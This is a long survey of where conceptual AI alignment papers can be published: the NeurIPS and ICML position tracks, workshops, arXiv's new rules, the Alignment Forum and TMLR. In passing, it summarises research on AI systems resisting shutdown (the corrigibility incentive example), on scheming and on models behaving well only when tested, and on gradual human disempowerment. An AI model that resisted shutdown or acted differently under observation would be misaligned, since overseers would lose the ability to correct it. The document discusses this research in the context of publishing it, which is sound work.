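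The NeurIPS 2025 position-paper track received 657 submissions, and the chairs rejected 140 of them (21%) before review, according to Engelhardt and Gorman's *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* (2025). Desk rejections in the main track are mostly for breaking rules. The position-paper chairs rejected papers for bad formatting too, but also when they had trouble following the argument or the title did not match it. People read every paper, sometimes three to a paper, and read each rejected paper a second time, without using AI.

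Many of the rejected papers were what Engelhardt and Gorman called "semi-technical". They made a technical argument, backed it with benchmarks and concluded that the community should adopt the proposed method. The chairs sent these to the main track or to workshops. They also admitted that their explanations to rejected authors had been too short, and let a few papers through after further debate. A conceptual alignment paper usually wouldn't be semi-technical, but it could easily fail the clarity test. Alignment researchers use their own vocabulary, and a chair who doesn't know the term "inner alignment" may have trouble following an argument that a specialist finds easy.

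In their October account, the chairs wrote that they had received "nearly 700" submissions, considered 496 in full after withdrawals and desk rejections, and accepted 40. NeurIPS (2025) does not reconcile "nearly 700" with the 657 reported in spring, and it may just be a generous rounding. The choice of denominator changes the acceptance rate:

- 40 of 496 papers considered in full is 8.1%, the rate the chairs gave as "approximately 8%".
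- 40 of all 657 submissions is 6.1%.
- The main track accepted 24.5% that year.

Neither position-track figure is strictly comparable with the main track's. The main track's total counts valid submissions before most of the reviewing, so it is more like the 657 than the 496, which leaves out every paper the chairs had already rejected. But the 657 includes papers rejected for their format, some of which the main track may not have counted as valid. The 6.1% is probably the better comparison, because the chairs were partly judging quality in their first screening. The new track may also have attracted more weak papers, because an opinion takes less work to write up than a set of experiments. NeurIPS says that its tracks have their own criteria and should not all follow the same process.

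Even allowing for these problems, the position track's acceptance rate was between a quarter and a third of the main track's. At the main track's rate, it would have accepted about 120 of the 496 papers, or about 160 of the 657.

Most of the difference was deliberate. The chairs wanted to give each accepted author more attention, through new presentation formats and help with communicating the work, and could only do that for a small group. They said that they rejected some papers with high scores, and that some excellent papers needed too much specialist knowledge to interest a broad audience or focused too much on technical methods. A rejection from this track was therefore weaker evidence of a bad paper than an 8% acceptance rate suggests. However, a committee that sees only the list of accepted papers can't tell which rejected papers scored well, so a rejected author gets no credit for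 a high score.

In 2025 the NeurIPS chairs also replaced the usual written reply to reviews with a survey, in which authors described how they would revise the paper, and an adjudication process, in which they could report misconduct by reviewers. The chairs cited research suggesting that rebuttals can be biased and can expose reviewers to bullying. They read the surveys when making decisions, but authors were frustrated that they couldn't discuss changes with the reviewers. Losing that discussion is a serious problem for conceptual papers, because a few rounds of questions may be the only way to find out where a reviewer misread the argument, whereas an author can correct a misread experiment by pointing to a table.

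Reviews also arrived late. According to NeurIPS (2026), about 35% of reviewers did not respond, and the chairs had to find replacements so that every paper had at least three reviews. If each paper started with three reviewers, and each independently had a 35% chance of not responding, about 73% of papers would have needed at least one replacement. In August, *What's Next on the Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2025) gave 18 September as the decision date, and the call for papers lists 25 September, but the chairs announced the results in October. By then some authors had missed deadlines at other conferences. The chairs had expected this and had emailed authors to suggest that they prepare their papers for submission elsewhere.

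The chairs defended their small selection but accepted much of the criticism. They recommended that future organisers aim for a higher acceptance rate, publish examples of suitable papers, and recruit more reviewers than they expect to need.

### The 2026 revision

NeurIPS changed most of this for the second year. The new chairs promised to bring standards, acceptance rates and deadlines closer to those of the other tracks, and restored a week of discussion between authors and reviewers. They also chose to recruit reviewers from a pool shared with the other tracks, partly because many people thought the 2025 track had been biased against technical subjects. NeurIPS can now withhold reviews from reviewers who neglect their reviewing duties, including reviews of their own main-track papers.

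The chairs gave more weight to how well an author argues for a position and less to whether it will get people talking, which should help careful conceptual work. In its 2026 call, NeurIPS accepts support from reasoning, experiments or analysis of the literature, and welcomes methods from any discipline. A philosopher can therefore submit a philosophical argument as it is. Authors must be able to summarise their central claim in fewer than three sentences, and must explain why at least part of the NeurIPS community should care about it. An alignment paper would therefore have to explain why its topic matters, which a post on the Alignment Forum could take for granted.

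In its call, NeurIPS requires authors to ground claims about machine learning systems in appropriate technical research, and adds that the "urgency or importance of one's position" is no excuse for a weak argument. An alignment paper that warns of catastrophe must therefore show how it could happen, based on what is known about actual systems. This is fair, but reviewers will have to decide how much extrapolation to accept when a paper is about systems that don't exist yet.

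NeurIPS also made the boundary with other tracks stricter. Authors must explain in up to 250 words why their paper belongs in the position track, and the chairs may reject it if it clearly meets another track's criteria. Literature reviews are ineligible, and nobody can move a paper between tracks after submission. A paper with both a theorem and a recommendation now carries some risk in either track, because a main-track reviewer may find the theorem too slight, while the position-track chairs may decide that the paper belongs in the main track. Conceptual papers without a formal result should be safer in the position track, since no other track clearly fits them, except possibly the main track under "Concept & Feasibility".

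### Papers written by AI

The most disputed change was a rule that people must substantially write the papers themselves. Authors may use AI tools in their research, but in the final text only for copy-editing and similar minor changes, and they must declare what they used. The main track has a different policy. NeurIPS (2026) announced on 2 June, in *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*, that the chairs would desk-reject 178 of the 969 submissions (18.4%) for breaking the rule and ask for proof that another 123 (12.7%) had followed it. The number of submissions had risen by almost half since 2025.

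The chairs used Pangram, a commercial detector. It divides a text into windows and flags each window that it gives a probability above 0.75 of containing AI-generated text. A paper's score is the share of its windows that Pangram flags, so a score of 100% doesn't mean that AI wrote every word. With Pangram's usual windows of 250 to 350 words, 28.2% of the submissions scored 100%.

Of the 536 submissions to the 2025 position track, 8.2% scored 100% for AI-written text, compared with 2.1% of the 996 submissions to the 2026 NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets. AI-written text had become more common in both tracks. The rate may be higher for position papers because a language model can produce a passable argument from a single sentence, while a dataset paper still requires a dataset.

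Long windows can exaggerate AI use, because a few generated sentences may be enough to flag a whole window. The chairs therefore moved to windows of about 100 words, which cut the share of papers scoring 90% or more from 42.7% to 12.7%. They then set these thresholds:

| Outcome | Pangram score | Further condition | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected, normally without appeal | 90% or more | None | 77 |
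| Rejected, normally without appeal | 80% or more | Author with several solo papers, at least one of them above the threshold, or with another desk rejection | 79 |
| Rejected, normally without appeal | 50% or more | Author declared no AI use, or made no declaration | 22 |
| Rejected unless the authors supply proof | 80% to 90% | None | 123 |

NeurIPS cited audits that put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1%, which would mean about one wrongly flagged paper in 969. NeurIPS also ran Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, written before ChatGPT was released, and none scored 50% or higher. That is reassuring, but a true error rate of almost 2% could also produce no errors in a sample of that size. The chairs then tested how different kinds of AI assistance affect the score, using passages from ten papers. Pangram flagged none of the passages that had only had permitted editing, and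 none in which AI had completed a fifth of the text or less. However, ten papers is a small sample, and the 2022 papers were written before people had spent several years reading AI prose, which may have changed how some of them write.

The thresholds also missed some offenders. When the chairs had ChatGPT write ten position papers, only seven scored 90% or more with the shorter windows. The chairs accepted these misses to avoid false accusations.

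In the 123 uncertain cases, NeurIPS gave authors until 15 June to share an online version of the paper with its editing history, identify a draft from before any AI editing, and show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked the result. Someone who writes in a shared online document could do this in an afternoon, but someone who drafts in a text editor and overwrites the file might have no earlier draft to show. The condition about solo papers mostly affects people who work alone, as many independent alignment researchers do, and only if they submitted several papers and one of them already scored above 80%. The chairs classed AI translation as borderline, so researchers who draft in another language cannot be sure whether they may use it.

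The reason the chairs, including the philosopher Seth Lazar, gave for the rule applies especially to conceptual work. They said that AI-generated text in argumentative writing can be slick but depart from what the authors meant, and that reviewers then have to check it. Bad prose does limited damage to an experimental paper if the code and data are sound. A conceptual paper consists of its prose, so a reviewer who doubts that the authors thought through each step has little else to rely on.

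NeurIPS scheduled decisions on the remaining papers for 24 September 2026, but by early October it had not reported on its blog how many it accepted. The desk rejections left at most 791 papers, or 668 if no author who had to supply proof did so. If the chairs carried out their plan to bring acceptance rates into line with the other tracks, they would have accepted roughly 165 to 195 of these, at least four times as many as in 2025. The list of accepted papers for the December conference will show whether they did.

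### Alignment papers in the two tracks

The ICML list for 2025 is the best place to count, because dblp gives every accepted title. A narrow rule is to count a paper if its title mentions safety, alignment or existential risk. Six of the 73 papers meet it, or 8%:

- *AI Safety should prioritize the Future of Work*, the only one that ICML selected for a talk
- *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*
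- *AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*
- *Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks*
- *Strong Consumer Protection is an Inalienable Defense for AI Safety in the United States*
- *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*

A wider rule that includes papers about keeping AI systems secure, trustworthy or under human control would add six titles, on authenticated delegation to AI agents, third-party evaluation, certified robustness, democratic control of AI, agents that serve their users rather than platforms, and formal methods for trustworthy agents. That makes 12 of 73, or 16%. Both counts rely on titles, so they could miss a paper whose title doesn't make its subject clear.

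Only minimum counts are available for other years. In 2024 the ICML track included at least two alignment papers, one on social choice and one on pluralistic alignment. In 2026 at least five titles meet the narrow rule, including *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, which appears on the programme of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026). The 40 papers at NeurIPS in 2025 included at least one, *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. According to slides hosted by NeurIPS, it presents a framework in which people adapt AI systems to human aims and also learn to understand and criticise those systems.

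*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman, Heitzig and colleagues, ICML 2024) shows what a good alignment position paper can do. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, then training the model to produce the kind they prefer. People disagree, so someone has to decide how to combine their judgements. Conitzer and colleagues argued that developers should use social choice theory, a field in which economists, philosophers and mathematicians have long studied how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

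A standard example from that theory shows the difficulty. Suppose raters are ranking three answers, A, B and C. A third of them rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds of the raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. A method that fits one score to each answer will score all three equally, even though every rater has a definite favourite. Developers who use such a method have chosen a way to settle disagreements, perhaps without noticing. The paper sets out the choices they face, such as whom to ask, what form the feedback should take and how to combine it, and proposes a research agenda.

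This work is partly foundational, since it concerns whose preferences an aligned system should follow. It makes the practical recommendation to approach the problem through an established discipline with its own theorems. Reviewers could see that the discipline existed and that the developers had not been using it, which made the position easier to defend than a claim about future systems.

*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, ICML 2025) is more speculative. It argues that people could lose control of their future without an AI system deceiving them or seizing power, as one does in most accounts of AI catastrophe. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI systems gradually take over these roles, a government that gets most of its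 revenue from automated companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. People could try to use their remaining influence in one area to protect their position in another, for instance by voting for laws that restrict the companies, but the companies would have more money to shape politics and opinion.

The obvious objection is that people would notice and act while they still could. Kulveit and colleagues replied that competition would push companies and states to keep replacing people even if nobody wanted the overall result. The disagreement is about how well institutions can coordinate, and no experiment on a language model would settle it. The paper is about as foundational as anything the position track has published on AI risk.

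The most prominent alignment paper at ICML 2026 criticised the field. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community Is Unintentionally Building A Censor's Toolkit*, argued that governments and companies can use alignment methods for censorship and manipulation, and that some already do. A method that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests can also train it to refuse questions about a massacre that a government wants people to forget. They traced the problem through training-data selection, the use of human preferences and the filtering of a model's answers. ICML selected the paper for a talk, and according to arxiviq (2026), a newsletter that summarises research papers, it won the Outstanding Position Paper Award. The program chairs and the position-track chairs announced ICML's 2026 awards in a single blog post.

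Ball and Hackemann's paper is about the consequences of alignment research, which makes it closer to the usual alignment position paper than Kulveit and colleagues' is. Of the six papers from 2025, only the one on disempowerment sets out a basic account of how things could go wrong. The others recommend priorities, methods or laws. No title on the 2025 list mentions deception by AI systems, power-seeking or resistance to shutdown, although these subjects fill a large part of the conceptual literature on alignment. Perhaps few researchers submitted papers on them, since the people who write about them have other places to publish. The format also discourages such papers, because authors have to say who should do what, and that is easier when the subject is regulation or research practice than when it is what it would mean for a machine to want something.

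## Safety workshops, preprints and forum posts

Researchers who write about AI systems deceiving people or resisting shutdown can present their work at a workshop, post it on a preprint server or publish it on the Alignment Forum. These outlets are usually faster than a conference and don't require an experiment or a call to action, but they give outsiders little evidence that anyone has checked the argument.

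### How a workshop comes to exist

Researchers who want to hold a workshop at a large conference must compete for a place. NeurIPS took proposals for 2026 between 21 April and 6 June. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, by Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, gave applicants three pages to describe the event and two to describe the organisers. Applicants had to list the problems they hoped to make progress on, explain why the field needed the workshop that year, and say how it would differ from earlier ones.

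NeurIPS (2026) received 477 workshop proposals, of which 454 were valid, and accepted 102. That acceptance rate, 22.5% of valid proposals, is slightly below the main track's 24.5% for papers in 2025. The chairs invited 1,021 reviewers, recruited 353 and assigned at least two to each proposal. They also tried to balance research areas and had a limited number of rooms in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta, so a good proposal in a crowded area could be rejected. Araujo, Dieng and colleagues noted in *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals* that competition had grown at ICLR.

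A workshop that welcomes conceptual research one year may not run the next, which can leave a researcher with nowhere to send their next paper. Zamzmi and colleagues told workshop applicants that belonging to an established series would neither help nor hurt them, and that NeurIPS might accept only one or two workshops on overlapping topics.

Conflict-of-interest rules are also awkward for a small field. Organisers can't give talks at their own workshop, and they, their doctoral students and their postdocs can't submit papers to it. Few people work on, say, the theory of how to make a system accept shutdown, so having an organiser who knows that subject well may exclude several of the most likely authors.

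### How workshops choose papers

Workshop organisers have much less time to judge papers than conferences do. NeurIPS suggested that authors submit workshop papers by 29 August 2026 and required organisers to send decisions by 29 September, whereas the main track took about four months. Zamzmi and colleagues advised organisers to recruit enough reviewers that each paper gets three reviews, as many as some conference papers get, and nobody reviews more than three papers. But organisers write their own review criteria, and most workshops don't give authors a chance to reply to reviewers.

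Workshops suit conceptual work well. Zamzmi and colleagues wrote that good workshops have helped researchers "explicitly contrast competing frameworks, and clarify essential questions", which nearly describes conceptual research. Workshops are for work in progress, so a paper can raise a problem without solving it. Organizers don't welcome work that has already appeared at a machine learning conference, so a workshop is a step towards publication.

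Acceptance rates for safety workshops can be hard to find. NeurIPS requires the organisers of a returning workshop to state in their proposal how many papers they received and accepted last time, but they don't have to publish the figures. A committee member who sees a workshop paper on a CV therefore usually can't look up the acceptance rate, though they could for a main-track paper. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the accepted papers are conceptual, either.

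### Safety workshops from 2015 to 2026

AI safety workshops have moved between the large conferences, and their names have changed with the field's interests. The table lists some of them.

| Year | Conference | Workshop | Formal proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | AAAI | AI and Ethics | Yes |
| 2017 | NeurIPS | Aligned Artificial Intelligence | No |
| 2019 | ICLR | Safe Machine Learning | No |
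| 2019–2023 | AAAI | SafeAI | Yes |
| 2019–2023 | IJCAI | AISafety | Yes |
| 2022 | NeurIPS | ML Safety | No |
| 2024 | ICML | Next Generation of AI Safety | No |
| 2026 | NeurIPS | Agents in the Wild; Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems | No |

SafeAI and its counterpart at IJCAI, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, published their papers through CEUR, a free online series for workshop proceedings. This gave authors a permanent, citable record, but may have kept them from publishing the same work later, since a journal such as TMLR could treat a CEUR paper as already published. NeurIPS avoids this problem by making all its workshop papers non-archival, and lets organisers decide whether to make accepted papers public.

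Workshop topics have moved towards systems already in use. The 2026 NeurIPS programme in Sydney includes workshops on verifying agents, on interpreting their behaviour and on the security of agents "in the wild". Some workshops still cover theory, such as *Foundations of Language Model Security: Theory, Practice and Fundamental Limits* in Paris. An author with a paper on what it means for a system to defer to people would have to present it as a contribution to one of these themes.

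### Corrigibility, an influential workshop paper

The best-known conceptual alignment paper from a workshop is *Corrigibility*, which Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong presented at AAAI's workshop on AI and ethics in January 2015. They called an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. The paper has no experiments. It analyzes what an agent with a shutdown button would have to value to leave the button alone.

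Suppose the agent expects 10 units of value from carrying on with its work and gets 4 for shutting down when somebody presses the button. It loses 6 if the button is pressed, so it will make some effort to stop people from pressing it. If the designers raise the reward for shutting down to 15, the agent gains 5 from a press and has a reason to cause one, perhaps by frightening people. If the designers instead compensate the agent for exactly the 6 it would lose, it gets 10 whether or not the button is pressed and has no reason to influence the button either way.

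This last approach, utility indifference, fails differently. An agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the shutdown button has no reason to keep the button working. It won't repair a fraying wire if the repair takes even a little effort, and for the same reason it may build other systems that ignore the button. Soares and his coauthors wanted the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour and pass it on to any system it built, but they reported that none of their proposals met all their requirements.

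"Corrigibility" states its problem clearly but does not solve it, and a main-track reviewer could reasonably have objected to that. An AAAI workshop published it in 2015, and alignment researchers now use "corrigibility" as a standard term. "The Off-Switch Game", which deals with a similar problem, also went to an AAAI workshop first, in 2017. IJCAI published it the same year, which added the conference credential.

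*Corrigibility* has had much more influence than most workshop papers. It benefited from appearing in 2015, when few people were writing technical papers on shutdown, and from AAAI publishing the workshop's papers as a technical report, which made it easy to cite. A paper on the same subject today would have to compete with ten years of work.

### Alignment Workshops without papers

Some events called workshops publish no papers. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, runs a series of Alignment Workshops. People submit an expression of interest to attend. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of the March event, describes two days of talks for more than 200 researchers, policymakers and others. FAR.AI posts recordings online. A speaker can list the talk on a CV, but the event produces no reviewed paper to cite.

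Several talks in London were conceptual. Christopher Summerfield of the University of Oxford compared research on scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue their own aims, with 1970s studies of ape language, and argued that the methods used to study scheming could be circular. Vincent Conitzer used game theory to discuss how to make safety tests indistinguishable from real use, so that a model can't behave well only when someone is testing it.

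Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued to the same audience that many theoretical proposals have little connection with how companies train and deploy models. In his view, theory has most impact when it addresses topics that practitioners care about, makes testable predictions, offers concrete solutions and allows for practical matters such as computing costs. That is good advice for someone proposing a training method. But *Corrigibility*, which showed that some natural solutions fail, would meet only some of these criteria, as would much of the work that gave alignment researchers their vocabulary.

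### What arXiv changed in October 2025

Many workshop authors also post their papers on arXiv, a free online repository. Its moderators check that a submission is suitable but don't peer-review it. Conferences long published little conceptual alignment research, so researchers posted it on arXiv instead. Examples include *Risks from Learned Optimization* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 research agenda by Amodei, Olah and colleagues that helped make safety a subject for machine learning researchers.

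On 31 October 2025 arXiv announced that it would consider position papers and review articles in computer science only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. Authors must supply proof, and arXiv will probably reject papers without it. arXiv blamed generative AI, which had made papers without new results so quick and easy to write that its volunteer moderators could not keep up. According to 404 Media, arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies".

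Those complaints are mostly about review articles. The case against position papers is weaker, although the NeurIPS chairs later found strong signs of AI-generated text in many of the position papers they received in 2026. That suggests arXiv had reason to worry about both kinds of paper.

arXiv described the change as enforcement of its existing practice. Position papers and reviews had never been on its list of accepted types, and moderators had let some through at their discretion, as The Decoder reported. An earlier version of arXiv's *Policies for specific content types* already listed "opinion pieces" and "proposals for future research" among the things it typically rejects. In practice, though, the notice changed a good deal. Moderators had previously made exceptions for review articles of academic interest by researchers they knew of, and authors had come to rely on their leniency.

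Acceptance by a workshop does not satisfy arXiv's rule. In a passage of the notice quoted by a commenter on Hacker News (dw64, 2025), arXiv explains that workshops usually review papers less strictly than journals and conferences do. Under the rule, a paper that passed three expert reviews at a safety workshop therefore has the same status as one that nobody has reviewed. A paper in the ICML or NeurIPS position track qualifies because both tracks are part of peer-reviewed conferences.

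The rule does not affect ordinary research papers, including those on the social effects of technology. 404 Media corrected its first report, which gave the impression that arXiv had stopped accepting any computer science paper still under review. Theoretical alignment papers should have little trouble, because a theorem is a new result. A conceptual paper that advocates no position is harder to classify. Moderators could treat a new definition of deception as research or as opinion, and they don't give authors feedback.

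Position-paper tracks require authors to state a position prominently, but an author who wants to get the same conceptual paper onto arXiv before the track's decision would do better to present it as a research article and play down any recommendation. Doing both requires preparing two versions, or waiting for the decision before posting to arXiv.

### Critics and defenders of the rule

The strongest criticism among the 236 comments on Hacker News came from jruohonen, who argued that arXiv had the situation backwards on workshops, because experts organise specialised workshops in their own niche and now often review papers better than large conferences do. The same commenter said that the growing number of papers makes good literature reviews more necessary, and accused arXiv of taking a stance on what science should be.

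Defenders replied that arXiv had relied on an assumption of good faith that no longer held. The commenter Maken pointed out that a long paper used to prove that its author had made some effort, but a language model can now produce one for less than it costs arXiv to deal with it. Singh (2025), writing for the research institute Data & Society, similarly argued that polished presentation no longer tells a reader much about substance. Another defender, swiftcoder, said that the rule only affected preprints that "contribute nothing new". Conceptual researchers would dispute that, since their contribution is often a new distinction or argument.

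Critics of arXiv's rule, which recognises only journals and conferences, have a point about alignment. A safety workshop may be the only place where all three reviewers know the literature on shutdown, and a conference can easily assign a shutdown paper to people who don't. But arXiv's volunteers need a rule they can apply quickly. They can't investigate how hundreds of workshops choose papers, and most workshops don't publish their acceptance rates. The current rule is crude but workable, and it could be fairer if arXiv also recognised workshops that publish their reviews and acceptance rates.

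### The endorsement rule and the unaffiliated author

arXiv made a second change on 21 January 2026. Until then, a first-time author could usually submit with an email address from a recognised university or research institution. Now a newcomer needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field, as Library Learning Space (2026) reported, while people who have already posted in that section are exempt. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the aim was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from submitting rubbish.

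arXiv asks endorsers to know the author or look at the paper, and to check that it suits the subject, but they don't review it. They must have posted enough papers in the field between three months and five years earlier. arXiv recommends that newcomers find related papers and write to their authors, but considers it inappropriate to email large numbers of people. A doctoral student can get an endorsement through a short conversation with a supervisor, but an independent researcher may have to ask a stranger.

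According to *Math Endorsement*, arXiv automatically endorses authors in mathematics only if they have both a previous paper and an institutional email address. An independent researcher who has already coauthored a mathematics paper may therefore still need a personal endorsement to post theoretical work there.

Suppose a philosopher with no university post writes a paper that distinguishes several kinds of deference in AI systems and ends with a recommendation to researchers. To post it on arXiv for the first time, she needs an endorser in computer science, but most of the academics she knows are in philosophy departments. Even if she finds one, a moderator may classify the paper as a position paper because of its recommendation. Presenting it at a workshop would not count as the peer review arXiv requires for position papers, so she would need a journal or conference to accept it. If she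 had chosen NeurIPS's 2026 position track, she would have waited from spring until late September for a decision, and after a rejection she would have had to start again.

The Stanford Digital Repository responded to arXiv's notice by inviting Stanford authors to deposit position papers there and immediately receive a DOI, a permanent identifier. Independent researchers can get a DOI from Zenodo, a general repository that accepts deposits from anyone. Readers with a link can find a paper in either repository as easily as on arXiv, but machine learning researchers who browse arXiv's daily listings will not see it.

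arXiv also tightened its penalties for careless use of AI. In 2026 it said that authors who submit unchecked output from a language model, such as references to papers that don't exist, risk a year's suspension. CERN Courier (2026) reported that some of them will afterwards have to submit only peer-reviewed work, typically until they have posted three such papers. arXiv normally holds all coauthors responsible. Research integrity experts welcomed the penalty but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Careful authors have little to fear from it, but an independent author who is suspended loses the main way of showing work to the field.

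An unaffiliated author therefore has good reason to submit to a position track early, since acceptance brings both a credential and access to arXiv. Rejection also does more harm than it did before October 2025, when an author could usually post a conceptual paper on arXiv even after a conference had rejected it.

### The Alignment Forum as informal review

The Alignment Forum has long published work that fits none of these formats. Its developers released a test version in July 2018 and officially launched it that October, replacing the Agent Foundations Forum. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, quotes them as saying that two decades earlier they might have founded a conference or a journal, but that an online forum could offer "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review".

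Posting on a forum is certainly faster than formal publication. An author can publish an argument of any length, read objections within days, and then correct the post or write another. This matters most for conceptual work, because authors often work out exactly what they mean only after a reader misunderstands them. Commenters can also ask follow-up questions, and later readers can see the exchange. *Risks from Learned Optimization* was posted as a series, so readers could discuss each part separately. Turner shared an early version of his results on power-seeking in a forum post in 2019, two years before NeurIPS published the paper.

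Commenters on the Forum choose what to read, so people who comment on a post about corrigibility have usually thought about the subject. That choice is also the Forum's main weakness, because some posts get a long technical discussion and others get none. When a post gets no comments, a reader can't tell whether experts found no mistake or none of them finished reading. Commenters may also address one paragraph they find interesting and ignore the central argument, while a conference reviewer has to judge the whole paper.

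Readers also vote on posts, and votes from users with a high score count for more, so the total partly reflects the judgement of established members. It doesn't show whether voters agreed with a post, enjoyed it or thought its argument was sound, and a post that criticises the field's common assumptions may do badly for reasons unrelated to its quality. Conference reviewers have prejudices too, but an area chair can overrule them.

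Only members can post and comment directly on the Forum. Others can write on LessWrong, the larger discussion site where Forum posts also appear, and moderators can move good contributions across. This route is easier than getting an endorsement from a stranger, and a newcomer with a strong argument has a fair chance of a reply from someone who knows the subject.

In 2021 adamShimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret tried to give the Forum the journal-style reviews it lacked. They asked for suggestions of posts, read the chosen ones closely and published an assessment of each as a whole. They produced only a few, because careful reviewing takes days and the Forum could not require anyone to do it. Conferences can require authors to review in return for considering their papers. Even a favourable review led to no formal decision, so an author could only put a link to the post on a CV.

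## TMLR and other machine learning journals

Journals have no conference date to meet, so their editors can allow a long discussion of a paper before deciding whether to publish it. Alignment Forum readers can also discuss an argument for months, but they can't accept it for publication. TMLR is the obvious journal for a conference-length paper. It began taking submissions in March 2022 as a faster companion to JMLR. Its homepage puts technical correctness ahead of "subjective significance", so that researchers can discuss topics that "may not yet be accepted in mainstream venues". Conceptual alignment work seems to be such a topic, although some of TMLR's other rules suit it less well.

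### From submission to decision

Authors can submit a paper at any time of year except during a winter break, which last ran from 2 December 2025 to 5 January 2026. They upload an anonymous PDF to OpenReview and recommend an action editor, who does roughly what an area chair does at a conference but works all year.

If the off-switch paper went to TMLR instead of NeurIPS, the action editor would have a week to decide whether to reject it without review. Broken anonymity and overlap with published work are clear grounds, as at a conference. But TMLR also lets editors reject a paper that is out of scope or that the journal lacks suitable reviewers for, and its guidelines for action editors add a lack of technical depth. A conceptual paper could be rejected on any of these grounds before anyone has assessed its argument.

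If the editor lets the paper through, OpenReview shows it to the public without the authors' names, and anyone with an account can comment. The editor assigns at least three reviewers, who get two weeks for a paper of up to 12 pages and four weeks for a longer one. Editors can also invite an outsider to review a single paper, so they could ask a philosopher who works on deference to review a paper on corrigibility. Members of the public can volunteer to review too, but TMLR warns editors against volunteers whose only credential is an unrecognisable personal email address, which could exclude some independent alignment researchers.

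The reviewers don't see one another's reports until all three are in. In these reports, they answer two yes-or-no questions instead of giving a score, then list the changes they want and mark which are critical for acceptance. A discussion of at least two weeks follows, in which authors can revise the paper as often as they like. For a conceptual paper, this is an advantage over NeurIPS. The reviewers then make their recommendations, and the editor accepts the paper, accepts it subject to minor changes, or rejects it.

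A paper rejected after review stays on OpenReview with its reviews. The authors can remain anonymous or add their names, but if they add their names, they can't submit a revised version to TMLR. If they have posted a preprint, they have little anonymity to protect, because a search for the title will identify them.

### Support and interest

TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* tells reviewers to judge mainly whether accurate and convincing evidence supports a paper's claims. They also judge whether the paper explains its findings clearly and whether some of TMLR's readers would be interested in them. A reviewer who is unsure about interest should assume it exists. The editors deliberately avoid the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel", and tell reviewers not to reject work for lacking these qualities.

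TMLR's acceptance criteria remove one of the main obstacles that conceptual papers face at conferences. A NeurIPS reviewer who thinks AI takeover is a fanciful worry can give a paper about it a low score for significance and still be following the instructions. A TMLR reviewer with the same opinion only has to accept that some researchers would learn from the paper. Authors therefore aren't penalized for working on a topic few people study, such as the theory of shutdown, or for a modest result, such as removing one assumption from an earlier theorem.

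TMLR also lets authors close a gap between claims and evidence by narrowing the claims, not only by adding experiments. For example, "The Off-Switch Game" argues that a robot unsure what a person wants always has a reason to wait for permission, and a reviewer might object that people make mistakes. Suppose the robot's action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8, and the person has a chance p of deciding wrongly, either blocking a good action or allowing a bad one. Waiting gains 5(1 − p) from the good cases and loses 4p in the bad ones, for an average of 5 − 9p. Acting at once averages 1, so waiting is better only when p is below 4/9, or about 44%. The authors could answer the objection without an experiment, either by adding this calculation or by limiting their claim to people who never err.

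### When the evidence is an argument

The question about evidence is harder to apply to purely conceptual claims. Under TMLR's policies, editors should turn down papers that make bold statements "unsupported by empirical or rigorous evidence". A proof is rigorous, but the policies don't mention careful arguments, so reviewers decide whether those count.

Some conceptual claims should still pass review. To show that two kinds of deference can occur separately, an author needs only one clear case of each without the other, and a reviewer can check the cases by reading them. Predictions are harder to support. For example, no one can yet produce convincing evidence that highly capable systems will hide their aims from their developers. The author could instead make a conditional claim, that a system would serve its aims by hiding them if they differ from its developers' aims and it expects the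 developers to retrain it if they find out. An argument can support that claim, but most readers want to know whether the conditions will ever hold. The journal might well accept the weaker paper, but it would leave out the prediction that the author wanted to defend.

Papers that mainly make recommendations also fit TMLR poorly, because its list of suitable papers includes formal descriptions of new learning tasks, analytical frameworks that advance the theory of practical learning methods, and surveys, but not position papers. A paper arguing mainly that researchers should stop treating deference as a single property would fit better in a position-paper track.

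TMLR's scope may also exclude some theory. The journal publishes work on the principles that enable intelligence "through learning", and the robot in the off-switch game doesn't learn anything. It starts with a belief about what the person wants and makes one choice. One could argue that a real robot would learn that belief, and a sympathetic editor would probably agree. An essay on what makes something an agent would be even harder to fit within the scope, and might do better at a philosophy journal.

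TMLR has looser rules on AI-assisted writing than NeurIPS's position-paper track. Authors may use language models as general-purpose tools if they take responsibility for the result, but the editors think a paper written with little or no human involvement is unlikely to meet their criteria. A researcher who drafts in another language and translates with AI therefore runs less risk at TMLR.

### Decision times, acceptance rates and certifications

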